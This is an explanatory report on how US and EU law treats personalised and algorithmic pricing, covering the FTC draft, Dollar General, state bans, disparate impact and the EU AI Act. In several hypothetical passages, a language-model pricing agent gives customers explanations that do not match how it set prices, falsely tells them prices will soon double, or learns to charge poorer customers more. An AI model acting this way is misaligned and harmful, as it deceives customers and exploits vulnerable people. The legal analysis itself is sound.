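The FTC published its draft policy statement on 19 August 2026 and invited comments for 30 days. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would not bind the public, and the FTC would still have to prove a breach of the law in each case.

In the draft, the FTC accepts that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. It proposes instead that a business should clearly disclose three things if its customers reasonably expect a price that does not depend on their personal data:

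- the fact that the price is personalised
- the basis for the personalisation
- the types of data behind it.

In the FTC's view, a business that does not tell customers it personalises prices is likely to be acting unfairly or deceptively. Telling a customer only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead. Customers' expectations vary by product. They expect an insurer to charge according to risk and a taxi app to charge more when cars are scarce, but they do not expect a supermarket to charge each household a different price for milk.

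The draft has seven examples of personalised prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. In one, a grocery chain charges more for milk because its data show several children in the household. In others, a hotel raises its price for a guest it believes is travelling to a funeral, and a shop charges more for a security camera because court records show the customer was recently a crime victim. The FTC also mentions a retailer that raises its online price for someone already in its shop or car park. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation that found a difference of this kind in Target's app, where a television cost $499 inside the store and $599 in the car park.

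An agent could arrive at any of these prices without instructions to exploit anyone. A learning algorithm can find that certain households keep buying milk at a higher price without knowing that they have children. A firm's objection that nobody there believed anything about the customer would probably fail. Some of the FTC's examples refer to what the data lead a company "to believe", but the examples are only illustrations and neither legal test requires a belief.

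If Instacart varied prices at random in its tests, as the company says, the tests would fall outside the three disclosures, and the FTC would have to challenge them under the ordinary legal standards.

### Explaining a price the agent worked out

A firm can easily disclose that a price is personalised and can usually list the types of data it gives its agent. The basis for the price is harder to disclose because, as Chen notes, a large model's prices are difficult to trace.

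How hard it is to disclose the basis for a price depends on what the FTC means by "basis". The FTC gives an example disclosure that would probably be enough, if accurate and complete: the price is based on the customer's willingness to pay, which the firm estimated from earlier purchases through the same account. A firm could write that sentence if it knew the agent's goal and what data the agent used, even if it didn't know how the agent reached a particular price. But the same sentence would be true of every customer's price, high or low.

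The FTC also compares its proposal with credit law, under which a company that charges someone more because of a credit report must tell them the specific basis for the higher charge. One purpose is to let people correct wrong data. A shopper could do that only if the firm identified the facts that raised the price, and the firm would need to know much more about its agent to identify them.

Firms can try to find out by experiment which facts about a customer changed the price. Suppose the learning algorithm that charged the third floor of the office building $3.50 for a can, when other floors paid $3.00, used both the floor each customer worked on and the hour they usually bought. The shop could run the algorithm again without the floor. If the price fell to $3.00, the floor had added 50 cents. But if everyone on the third floor bought at four o'clock, the algorithm might still produce $3.50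 from the hour alone. Removing only the hour might change nothing either. Neither fact would then seem to matter when tested alone, although together they accounted for the whole difference.

A language-model agent creates two further problems. It can take in facts the firm never chose to collect. Moffatt, for example, told Air Canada's chatbot about a death in the family, and an agent that set fares could use such a message to raise the price, much like the hotel in the FTC's example. The agent can also give a fluent explanation of its price that does not match how it set the price. If the firm gave a customer a false explanation, it would be making a new misleading statement, even if nobody at the firm knew the explanation was false.

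The draft contains no exception for firms that cannot explain their agents' prices. A cautious firm could give the agent fewer types of data, use a simpler model, or charge everyone the same price.

### The October 2026 orders and Dollar General

The FTC says in the draft that nobody has a good understanding of how common personalised pricing is. It began a study in 2024 with orders to eight companies, but Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration shelved it. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced a new inquiry into personalised prices and pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names the nine companies that received orders: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart.

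The companies must describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the first replies are due around mid-December. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders are not a finding that any of the companies broke the law, but a company that has to document how it sets prices will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

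Two days before that announcement, the FTC and 20 states sued Dollar General, a discount chain with more than 21,000 stores, in a federal court in Tennessee. The case is relevant because it concerns overcharges that, by the company's account, nobody chose. It has nothing to do with personalised pricing, and the reported allegations do not involve a pricing agent. *FTC and 20 states sue Dollar General* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege that the chain's tills charged more than its shelf prices for years and that customers complained about this nearly 30,000 times between 2019 and March 2026.

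Dollar General's staff are supposed to replace the shelf labels when prices change. If they don't, the till has the new price while the label still shows the old one. A *Guardian* investigation, which Arshad cites, concluded that the overcharges often happened because there were too few workers to keep thousands of paper labels up to date.

Dollar General denies that the overcharges were intentional or negligent, according to Vuocolo (2026), in *Dollar General faces FTC lawsuit alleging 'deceptive pricing practices'*. The company says its goal is complete accuracy and that "occasional price discrepancies can occur" despite its policies. The FTC points to "insufficient safeguards". If the FTC proves the overcharges, the denial would do little to defend against a deception claim, because a shelf label with the wrong price can mislead a reasonable shopper whatever caused the error. The denial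 could matter more to how much the company has to pay.

That may be why the complaint also alleges that the company's leaders knew how widespread the problem was and failed to fix it. Dollar General had already reached seven settlements in six states since 2019 and paid about $6 million in penalties. Money Talks News' *FTC, 20 States Sue Dollar General for Allegedly Overcharging Shoppers* (2026) reports that the FTC is also relying on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a law about financial information. The FTC can enforce parts of that act as if they were its own rules, which may let it seek refunds without proving dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

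An earlier settlement suggests what adequate safeguards might be. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General* lists the terms. Each store must have at least two unannounced price audits a year, and a store that fails three in twelve months must undergo a more thorough check. The company must correct known errors within 24 hours and put up a notice at every till promising to honour the lowest posted price. A shop with a pricing agent could do most of this automatically by comparing the price each customer saw with the price it charged. If it never made that comparison, it would struggle to argue that no person could have known about its overcharges.

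### State laws and the limits of disclosure

New York was the first state to require a notice of personalised pricing. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025 and, with some exemptions, makes firms display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". European Union law also requires traders to disclose automated personalisation. New York's notice need not give the basis for the price, so a firm can comply without understanding how its agent set it.

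Groundwork Collaborative criticises the law for that reason. Shoppers cannot learn from the notice which data the firm used or whether the data raised or lowered the price, and it is not clear what they could do about it. The FTC's proposal would partly address this criticism by adding the basis and the types of data to the disclosure.

The main argument for disclosure is that it gives people a chance to avoid a higher price. The FTC suggests that a shopper who knows about the personalisation could use private browsing, go to a retailer with uniform prices, or decide not to buy. Unlike a complete ban, disclosure also allows personalised prices that help some customers. The limited research that the FTC cites suggests that personalised pricing tends to raise firms' profits, while some consumers gain and others lose. But the FTC also cites work suggesting that consumers are less likely to benefit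 as the methods become more sophisticated.

Since 1 October 2026, Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act has prohibited food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set higher food prices for consumers, Lent and colleagues explain. A firm can comply by keeping personal data away from its pricing agent, even if it can't explain the agent's prices. If the agent receives the data and learns to charge some people more, the firm has arguably used the data, even though no person told the agent to charge them more.

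The word "higher" may be hard to apply, because it requires a price to compare with. If an agent sets a separate price for every customer, there may be no standard price. A retailer could also set a high list price for every product and describe each personalised price as a discount.

Other states have gone further. Connecticut has banned personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services from July 2027 and will require other businesses to disclose their use of it. New Jersey has banned personalised grocery prices from August 2027, in the first state law to let consumers sue over the practice. New York's legislature passed a general ban in June 2026, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in August. The New York City Council passed its own ban in November, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction. Lent and colleagues, who write for retailers, warn that many of the bills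 pending across the country may be too broad and may ignore what consumers expect.

Random tests like Instacart's would probably fall outside any law that applies only to prices based on personal data. Disclosure does little for someone who has no choice. One of the FTC's examples is a taxi app that charges a passenger more for a ride to hospital because data suggest a life-threatening emergency. The app could explain how it had set the fare, and the passenger would still have to pay it. In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether a personalised price can be unfair even when the firm has fully disclosed it.

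## Prices that burden one group without intent

A firm's prices can burden one racial group more than others even if the firm has no data about anyone's race. *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, a 2015 investigation by the American non-profit news organisation ProPublica, examined The Princeton Review's prices for online tutoring for the SAT, a university entrance exam. Customers had to enter a postcode before they saw a price, and the same course cost $6,600 in some places and as much as $8,400 in others. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to see one of the higher prices, whatever the area's income.

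Prices also tended to be higher in wealthy areas, but wealth did not explain the whole pattern. One postcode in Flushing, New York, was 70.5 per cent Asian and had a median household income of $41,884, lower than most, yet customers there saw the top price. Customers in affluent parts of Dallas saw the lowest. ProPublica compared the prices with census figures for each postcode but had no sales records, so it could show which prices Asian residents would see but not what Asian customers paid.

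A group of Harvard students noticed the differences first. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, they describe entering 32,989 postcodes and finding three prices for a smaller package. It cost $2,760 in about 74 per cent of postcodes, $3,000 in 18 per cent and $3,240 in 8 per cent.

The Princeton Review replied that it set prices by region, based on its costs and the local competition. It said that the expensive areas also had more journalists, Democratic voters and finance workers, and that calling such "incidental differences" discrimination misused the word. ProPublica accepted that the company had not intended the result. The company had used a price list for large regions, some spanning several states, rather than a pricing agent, which could produce the same pattern street by street.

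### Pricing by a trait the agent never sees

Suppose an online tutor gives a learning algorithm only each visitor's home district and whether they buy. A lesson costs the tutor $60 to provide, and the algorithm tries prices of $100 and $120 on similar groups of 1,000 visitors from each of two districts.

| District | Asian visitors | Profit at $100 | Profit at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 700 of 1,000 | $20,000 (500 sales) | $24,000 (400 sales) |
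| Southside | 100 of 1,000 | $20,000 (500 sales) | $18,000 (300 sales) |

The algorithm sets a price of $120 in Northside, perhaps because few other tutors work there, and $100 in Southside. Everyone in a district sees the same price. But 700 of the 800 Asian visitors live in Northside, so Asian visitors see an average price of $117.50. Only 300 of the 1,200 other visitors live there, so their average is $105. The algorithm has produced a racial gap of $12.50 without any data on race.

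The district is a proxy for race here, a fact that partly stands in for it. The tutor could delete the district from the data, but another fact might stand in for the district, as the hour did for the floor in the office shop. Suppose the algorithm uses each visitor's school instead. Each district has one school, and nine out of ten visitors go to the one in their own district, whatever their race, while the rest go to the other. If the algorithm charges $120 at the Northside school and $100 at the Southside one, the two groups' average prices are $116 and $106. Deleting the district reduces the gap only from $12.50 to $10.

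A model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak proxies, and a language-model agent might pick up clues from a customer's name or way of writing. To find out whether this is happening, a firm has to measure the prices each group sees, which is difficult if it does not know its customers' race. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for certain home loans, so they test their models using estimates of race based on surnames and addresses.

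### Treatment, impact and justification

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens a protected group more without adequate justification. The tutor in the example did not tell the algorithm to charge Asian customers more or choose the district as a disguise for race, either of which would have made the tutor liable for disparate treatment.

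Learning about the gap afterwards would probably not change this. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly helped men, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting "because of" an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. Courts have used similar reasoning under other discrimination laws. A firm that reads a report like ProPublica's and keeps its prices can still say it did not intend the pattern, although a court may treat its indifference as evidence of intent.

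In an impact claim, intent is irrelevant. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out the usual steps in a 2013 rule on housing:

1. The claimant proves that a particular practice puts a disproportionate burden on a protected group, or predictably will.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest that is not itself discriminatory.
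3. The claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

If a law of this kind covered tutoring, the $12.50 gap alone would not be enough, because the Supreme Court requires proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the "safeguards" against abusive claims. The claimant could meet that requirement by pointing to the use of districts. With a large model, a court might have to accept the whole model as the policy, because nobody could isolate the part that caused the disparity.

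The tutor would then have to justify the two prices. Lessons cost $60 to provide in both districts, so the tutor could not justify them by cost and would have to argue that higher profit is itself a sufficient reason. If courts accepted that argument for every profitable practice, few impact claims over prices could succeed. The Princeton Review would have had a better case, since it said its tutors typically lived near their students and charged local rates. But the Harvard students thought online lessons should in theory cost the same everywhere, because the company could use the same tutors wherever the customer lived.

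The claimant might propose a single price as the less discriminatory practice. The tutor makes $44,000 with two prices. It would make $40,000, about 9 per cent less, by charging $100 everywhere, or $42,000 by charging $120 everywhere. Either would close the gap, but the $120 price would do so by charging Southside more, and no Asian customer would pay less than before. The test does not specify how much profit a firm must give up. A lender may face an easier choice, because it can often train several risk models that predict defaults about equally well and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups.

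### Why a loan and a lesson differ

Whether a firm has to justify its prices in this way depends mainly on what it sells.

| What the firm sells | Main federal law | Is impact enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented housing and home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes |
| Car loans, credit cards and personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No, under a federal rule in force since July 2026, which campaigners are challenging in court |
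| Tutoring, groceries and most other retail sales | Section 1981 of the civil rights laws | No |

Section 1981 dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that it covers only intentional discrimination, and in 2020 that the claimant must show they would have been treated differently but for their race. The tutor could therefore charge Northside more for lessons without giving a reason, although a mortgage lender whose agent charged Northside borrowers more would have to justify its rates.

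Whether disparate impact applies does not depend on whether the seller is online, although ProPublica wrote that it "does not apply to the online world". The Fair Housing Act covers a lender's website as well as its branches, and a tutor with a shopfront does not have to justify their prices any more than an online tutor does.

Software vendors can also face disparate-impact claims. In 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts let renters pursue one under the Fair Housing Act against SafeRent Solutions, whose software scored their applications for landlords. SafeRent settled the following year. The case concerned tenant selection, not rent, but the Act also covers the terms of a tenancy.

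### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order gave the attorney general and several agencies 45 days to review pending cases that relied on that liability, including credit and housing cases. That September HUD told its staff to prioritize cases of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

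The largest change for prices came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal fair-lending rules. Those rules had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed it. A neutral criterion now breaks the rules only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. If a lender's algorithm had found the Northside pattern by itself, the lender could answer that no person intended it.

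The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and if covering disparate impact fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent, or "otherwise make unavailable," a home because of race, and the court read the quoted phrase as referring to consequences. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race but has no such phrase.

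The rule's opponents note that the section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans has no such phrase either, and the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to it anyway. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute has no such exemption, but a 1976 Senate report on it said that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". Two federal appeals courts have found that the statute covers disparate impact, although the CFPB notes that neither analysed the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

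The CFPB worries that the test leads lenders to consider race when they design policies, and to avoid new methods that might widen access to credit. Opponents answered that the agency had given no example of lenders considering race when designing policies. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

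The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a campaign group, sued in May 2026 with three other organisations. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names BLDS and SolasAI among them. Both help lenders test their models for bias, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, and it took effect on 21 July. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB.

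Borrowers can still bring impact claims under the statute, because courts, not the CFPB, ultimately decide what it means. But the statute protects a lender that follows a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender could therefore rely on the rule to defend the prices it charges now.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. HUD proposed in January to delete its regulations on these claims, but HUD (2026) still described this as a proposal in August. Deleting the regulations would not end the claims, because the Supreme Court has held that the act itself allows them. Courts would have to settle the details of the test, and people with a claim could expect less help from HUD.

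### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can enforce their own laws regardless of the CFPB's rule. NFHA (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in fields including housing and lending. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that also cover places open to the public, so a shopper there might have a claim over an ordinary retail price. But California's general law on discrimination by businesses, the Unruh Act, requires proof of intent in most cases.

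The Massachusetts attorney general used a consumer protection law against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unequal outcomes for Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, in both its algorithm's decisions and its staff's. Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million and change its practices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

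One of the algorithm's inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, the federal measure of the share of a college's former students who default on their loans soon after repayment begins. An applicant who had never missed a payment could lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. *No AI Law?*, an analysis by the law firm Hudson Cook, explains that the model had three stages, two of which could reject applicants before it calculated a risk score, and that the state examined all three. A lender that tested only its final offers would have missed any bias in the earlier stages.

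The state alleged that Earnest failed to take precautions, which is similar to alleging negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone there wanted to disadvantage a group. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the state's theory was correct. The case also dealt more with who got a loan than with how much the loan cost.

### Studies of loan prices

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace, is the best-known study of race and algorithmic loan pricing. Researchers who find that two groups pay different interest rates usually cannot rule out a difference in risk. To avoid this problem, the study uses American mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. The companies charge for the guarantee mainly according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative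 to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both, the lender faces about the same credit risk from each, so credit risk gives it little reason to charge them different rates.

In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the larger gap is about $237 a year. The gaps were about 40 per cent smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms than at traditional lenders. But in the published version, from 2022, the gaps for mortgages with these guarantees were similar at both types of lender. One explanation offered in the study is that lenders may have charged more where borrowers had fewer alternatives or were less likely to shop around, as the tutor's algorithm did in Northside.

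A study that looks only at interest rates can mistake a difference in what borrowers chose for a difference in what lenders charged. Mortgage borrowers can pay a lump sum at the start, known as points, in return for a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021) found that minority borrowers in a sample of government-insured mortgages paid higher rates but correspondingly less in points, and that lenders were offering everyone the same choices.

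More accurate models may widen the gap even if they do not infer anyone's race. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of mortgage default. The newer methods were more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from them. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the models' ability to fit complicated patterns and less to their inferring borrowers' race from other data.

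In a 2024 study, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave language models from three leading companies real mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in rates. Newer models may behave differently. A lender that gave its model an applicant's race would also risk a claim of disparate treatment, since the CFPB's new rule still bars race as a variable in credit scoring.

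### When groups differ in cost

Sellers and many economists object that prices can differ between groups because costs do. Suppose drivers in one group average $600 a year in insurance claims and drivers in another average $500. If an insurer charges everyone $550, the second group pays for part of the first group's risk. Some of its members may buy less cover or move to an insurer that charges them $500, and the first insurer then has to raise its price.

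Impact law does not require every group to pay the same average price, though the objection would be strong against a rule that did. It lets a firm defend a gap by showing that the practice is necessary, and a real difference in cost can be a good reason. That defence does not justify the Northside price, which was based on what customers would pay and not on what the lesson cost. Part of the gap that Bartlett and colleagues measured may have had a similar source.

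An input that predicts cost can still be challenged. The default rate at an applicant's college may help predict the applicant's own risk, but a lender could use that person's income and payment record instead. Under a 2021 Colorado law on insurers' algorithms and outside data, the test is whether the harm to a protected group exceeds what the data's link to losses and other insurance costs can reasonably explain. To defend a price on this basis, an insurer has to know which part of it reflects cost, and it may not know this if a learned model combined cost and willingness to pay in a single number.

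### European law and insurance premiums

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination," and its rules on race cover far more prices than American federal law does. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to goods and services available to the public, including housing. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. So the tutor would have to justify the Northside price under EU law in Paris, but not under federal law in New York.

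In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to a practice based on location. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach, in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to stop theft and tampering. The court accepted that this could be a legitimate aim, but the company also had to show that no less harmful method would work and that the harm to the residents was not excessive. The claimant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma but could still rely on the directive. By the same reasoning, a non-Asian customer in Northside might be able to challenge the $120 price.

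A separate directive covers sex discrimination in goods and services. It originally let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), brought by a Belgian consumer association, the Court of Justice struck down this exception because it had no time limit and conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when they set premiums for new contracts, even if it predicts claims accurately.

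The ruling concerned the direct use of a person's sex, and insurers kept most of the proxies for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a car insurer may still charge more for a powerful engine, even if men are more likely to drive such cars, provided engine power is a risk factor in its own right. In 2017 the *Guardian*, citing figures from the price-comparison site Confused.com, reported that the gap between British men's and women's car insurance premiums had grown since the ruling.

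Some of that gap may reflect real differences in how people drive, what they drive and how far. But a pricing agent can often infer a driver's sex from occupation, car and annual mileage. An insurer would have to show that each of these facts predicts claims among men and among women separately, and not only because it indicates the driver's sex. The EU's AI Act adds duties for firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, but does not list car insurance among its high-risk uses.

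## The EU AI Act and pricing

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk, requires some other systems to be identified as AI, and has no specific rules for most of the rest. Most pricing agents fall outside the high-risk class.

Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The provider of a pricing agent is usually the vendor, but a deployer that builds its own agent is also its provider. Under Article 3, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A person wrote every step of the corner shop's fixed repricing rule, so the rule infers nothing and the Act does not cover it.

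### Which pricing agents are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Two entries under point 5, on essential services, matter for prices. They cover systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, and systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the list on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Lehtmets (2026). It appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

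The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payments. An agent that estimates the highest price someone will accept does not assess this, so the draft leaves pricing systems out of Annex III's credit entry, even if they use credit scores. But a single system that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness and also sets the interest rate is high-risk.

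Whether a bank's pricing software is high-risk can therefore depend on how the software is divided. If a single model reads a loan application, assesses the borrower and returns an interest rate, the whole model is high-risk. Suppose a second bank instead buys a score from a credit agency and gives it, along with the customer's postcode, to a separate agent that sets the rate. The agency's scoring system is high-risk but the bank's pricing agent is not, even though a pattern like the one in Northside could easily arise in the pricing agent. Under the draft, regulators and providers have to decide case by case whether there are really two systems, by looking at their components, goals and connections.

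A credit score used to decide whether someone can rent a flat is high-risk, because the Act treats housing as an essential service. An agent that sets the rent is outside the credit-scoring entry because it doesn't assess anyone's ability to pay. Credit scoring for premium credit cards or holiday loans is also outside the entry, because the Commission does not consider these essential.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that sets a premium by predicting a group's annual medical costs and adding expenses and a profit margin. The draft also includes private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and policies that pay off a loan if the borrower dies. It excludes car and home insurance, and software that only handles claims. The guidelines will only show how the Commission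 reads the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice can disagree, although Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, writes that they will decide whether life and health pricing models come within the Act's rules.

No entry in Annex III covers the pricing of groceries, hotel rooms or rented homes. The Commission describes the annex as "an exhaustive list", according to Modulos, a company that sells AI compliance software, so a use missing from it does not become high-risk by resembling one that is listed. The Commission can add uses, but only in areas the annex already covers. It might be able to add rent-setting under essential services, but probably not the pricing of a can of cola.

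The Act's bans still apply to ordinary pricing agents. If an agent talks to customers, its provider must also design it so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

### Exploiting customers who are short of money

Article 5 bans certain practices for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans apply only if the practice has the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

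Suppose a firm that delivers heating oil gives a learning algorithm each customer's past orders and the goal of maximising profit. Customers with savings compare suppliers and fill their tanks in summer, while those without savings order 100 litres at a time, usually in a cold week, and rarely look elsewhere. The algorithm learns to charge €1.30 a litre for small orders instead of €1.00, even though a separate delivery fee already covers the cost of the trip. A household that buys 1,500 litres a year in small orders therefore pays €450 extra. Nobody has noticed that the algorithm charges poor customers more, which it was never instructed to do.

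A firm cannot escape the bans just by showing that no person intended the outcome. In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn to manipulate or deceive simply because doing so improves its performance, but the bans can still apply. The objective of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, and even without that objective, the effect of distorting behaviour is enough.

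A regulator would first have to show that the algorithm exploits a specific economic situation. The European Commission counts extreme poverty as such a situation and says that temporary conditions, such as unemployment or too much debt, may also qualify. Targeting people through a close proxy, such as a postcode, can be exploitation, but using broad facts, such as which phone a person owns or how often they travel, is not. The size of an oil order falls in between, because some people who order 100 litres are poor and others have small tanks.

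It is harder to say how the price distorted anyone's behaviour. A family with no heating would have bought the oil anyway and has only paid more for it. The firm could argue that the ban is on pushing people into bad decisions, and that buying oil in a cold week is a sensible one. The regulator could reply that a customer who knew about the €1.00 price would have asked for it or tried another supplier. The guidelines give the regulator some support, because one of their examples of harm is insurance pricing that exploits people's economic situation by charging those on lower incomes more for the same cover. But they do not explain which decision the higher premium distorts.

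Whether the harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. An extra €450 a year could be significant for a household in poverty, but an extra 50 cents for a can of cola would not be.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system does not automatically count as exploiting poorer people if biased training data accidentally make it treat them worse. But a firm does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and it fails to correct the problem. It also matters whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions.

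The heating-oil algorithm used accurate data and raised the price of small orders because those customers had little choice. That is closer to learned manipulation, which the bans cover even if no person intended it, than to accidental bias. Still, a firm that had tested for this result and missed it could reasonably argue that no person could have known, at least until customers complained. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

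Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to matter for a language-model agent that talks to customers. If the oil firm's agent learned to tell people, falsely, that the price would double the next day, that would be a deceptive technique, and it would be much easier to show that customers had changed their decisions. The guidelines also describe a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A chatbot that occasionally gets a fact wrong, as Air Canada's did, would probably not breach the ban if its provider had warned users about its limits and taken precautions.

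The ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c), could cover some prices that the other two bans do not, because it requires neither distorted behaviour nor significant harm. It applies to systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban might apply to an oil price that depended on a score built from a customer's social media posts. If the price depended on past oil orders, the setting would be the same, and a regulator would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

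### Who must do what

The heating-oil firm has no further duties under the Act if its agent only sets prices. The provider and deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that prices health insurance, have many more.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 17 | Provider | Manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, test its accuracy, document how it works, and make it keep logs |
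| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is being used in decisions about them |
| 27 | Deployers of the credit and insurance systems in point 5, public bodies, and firms that provide public services | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and report the result to the regulator |
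| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person whom it significantly and adversely affects |

Article 14 also requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on them, which is the Law Commission's concern about automation complacency. Article 26 requires these people to have training and the authority to act. An employee who accepts four hundred premiums each morning without looking at them would hardly meet this standard. A health insurer that argues in its defence that no person considered its prices may therefore be admitting to a breach.

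Under Article 25, a firm can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without building it. A bank that uses a general-purpose language model to judge borrowers' creditworthiness becomes a provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

The impact assessment under Article 27 must set out who will be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that gives an idea of how to do this. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale and does not average across rights, so a good result for privacy cannot offset a bad one for equal treatment.

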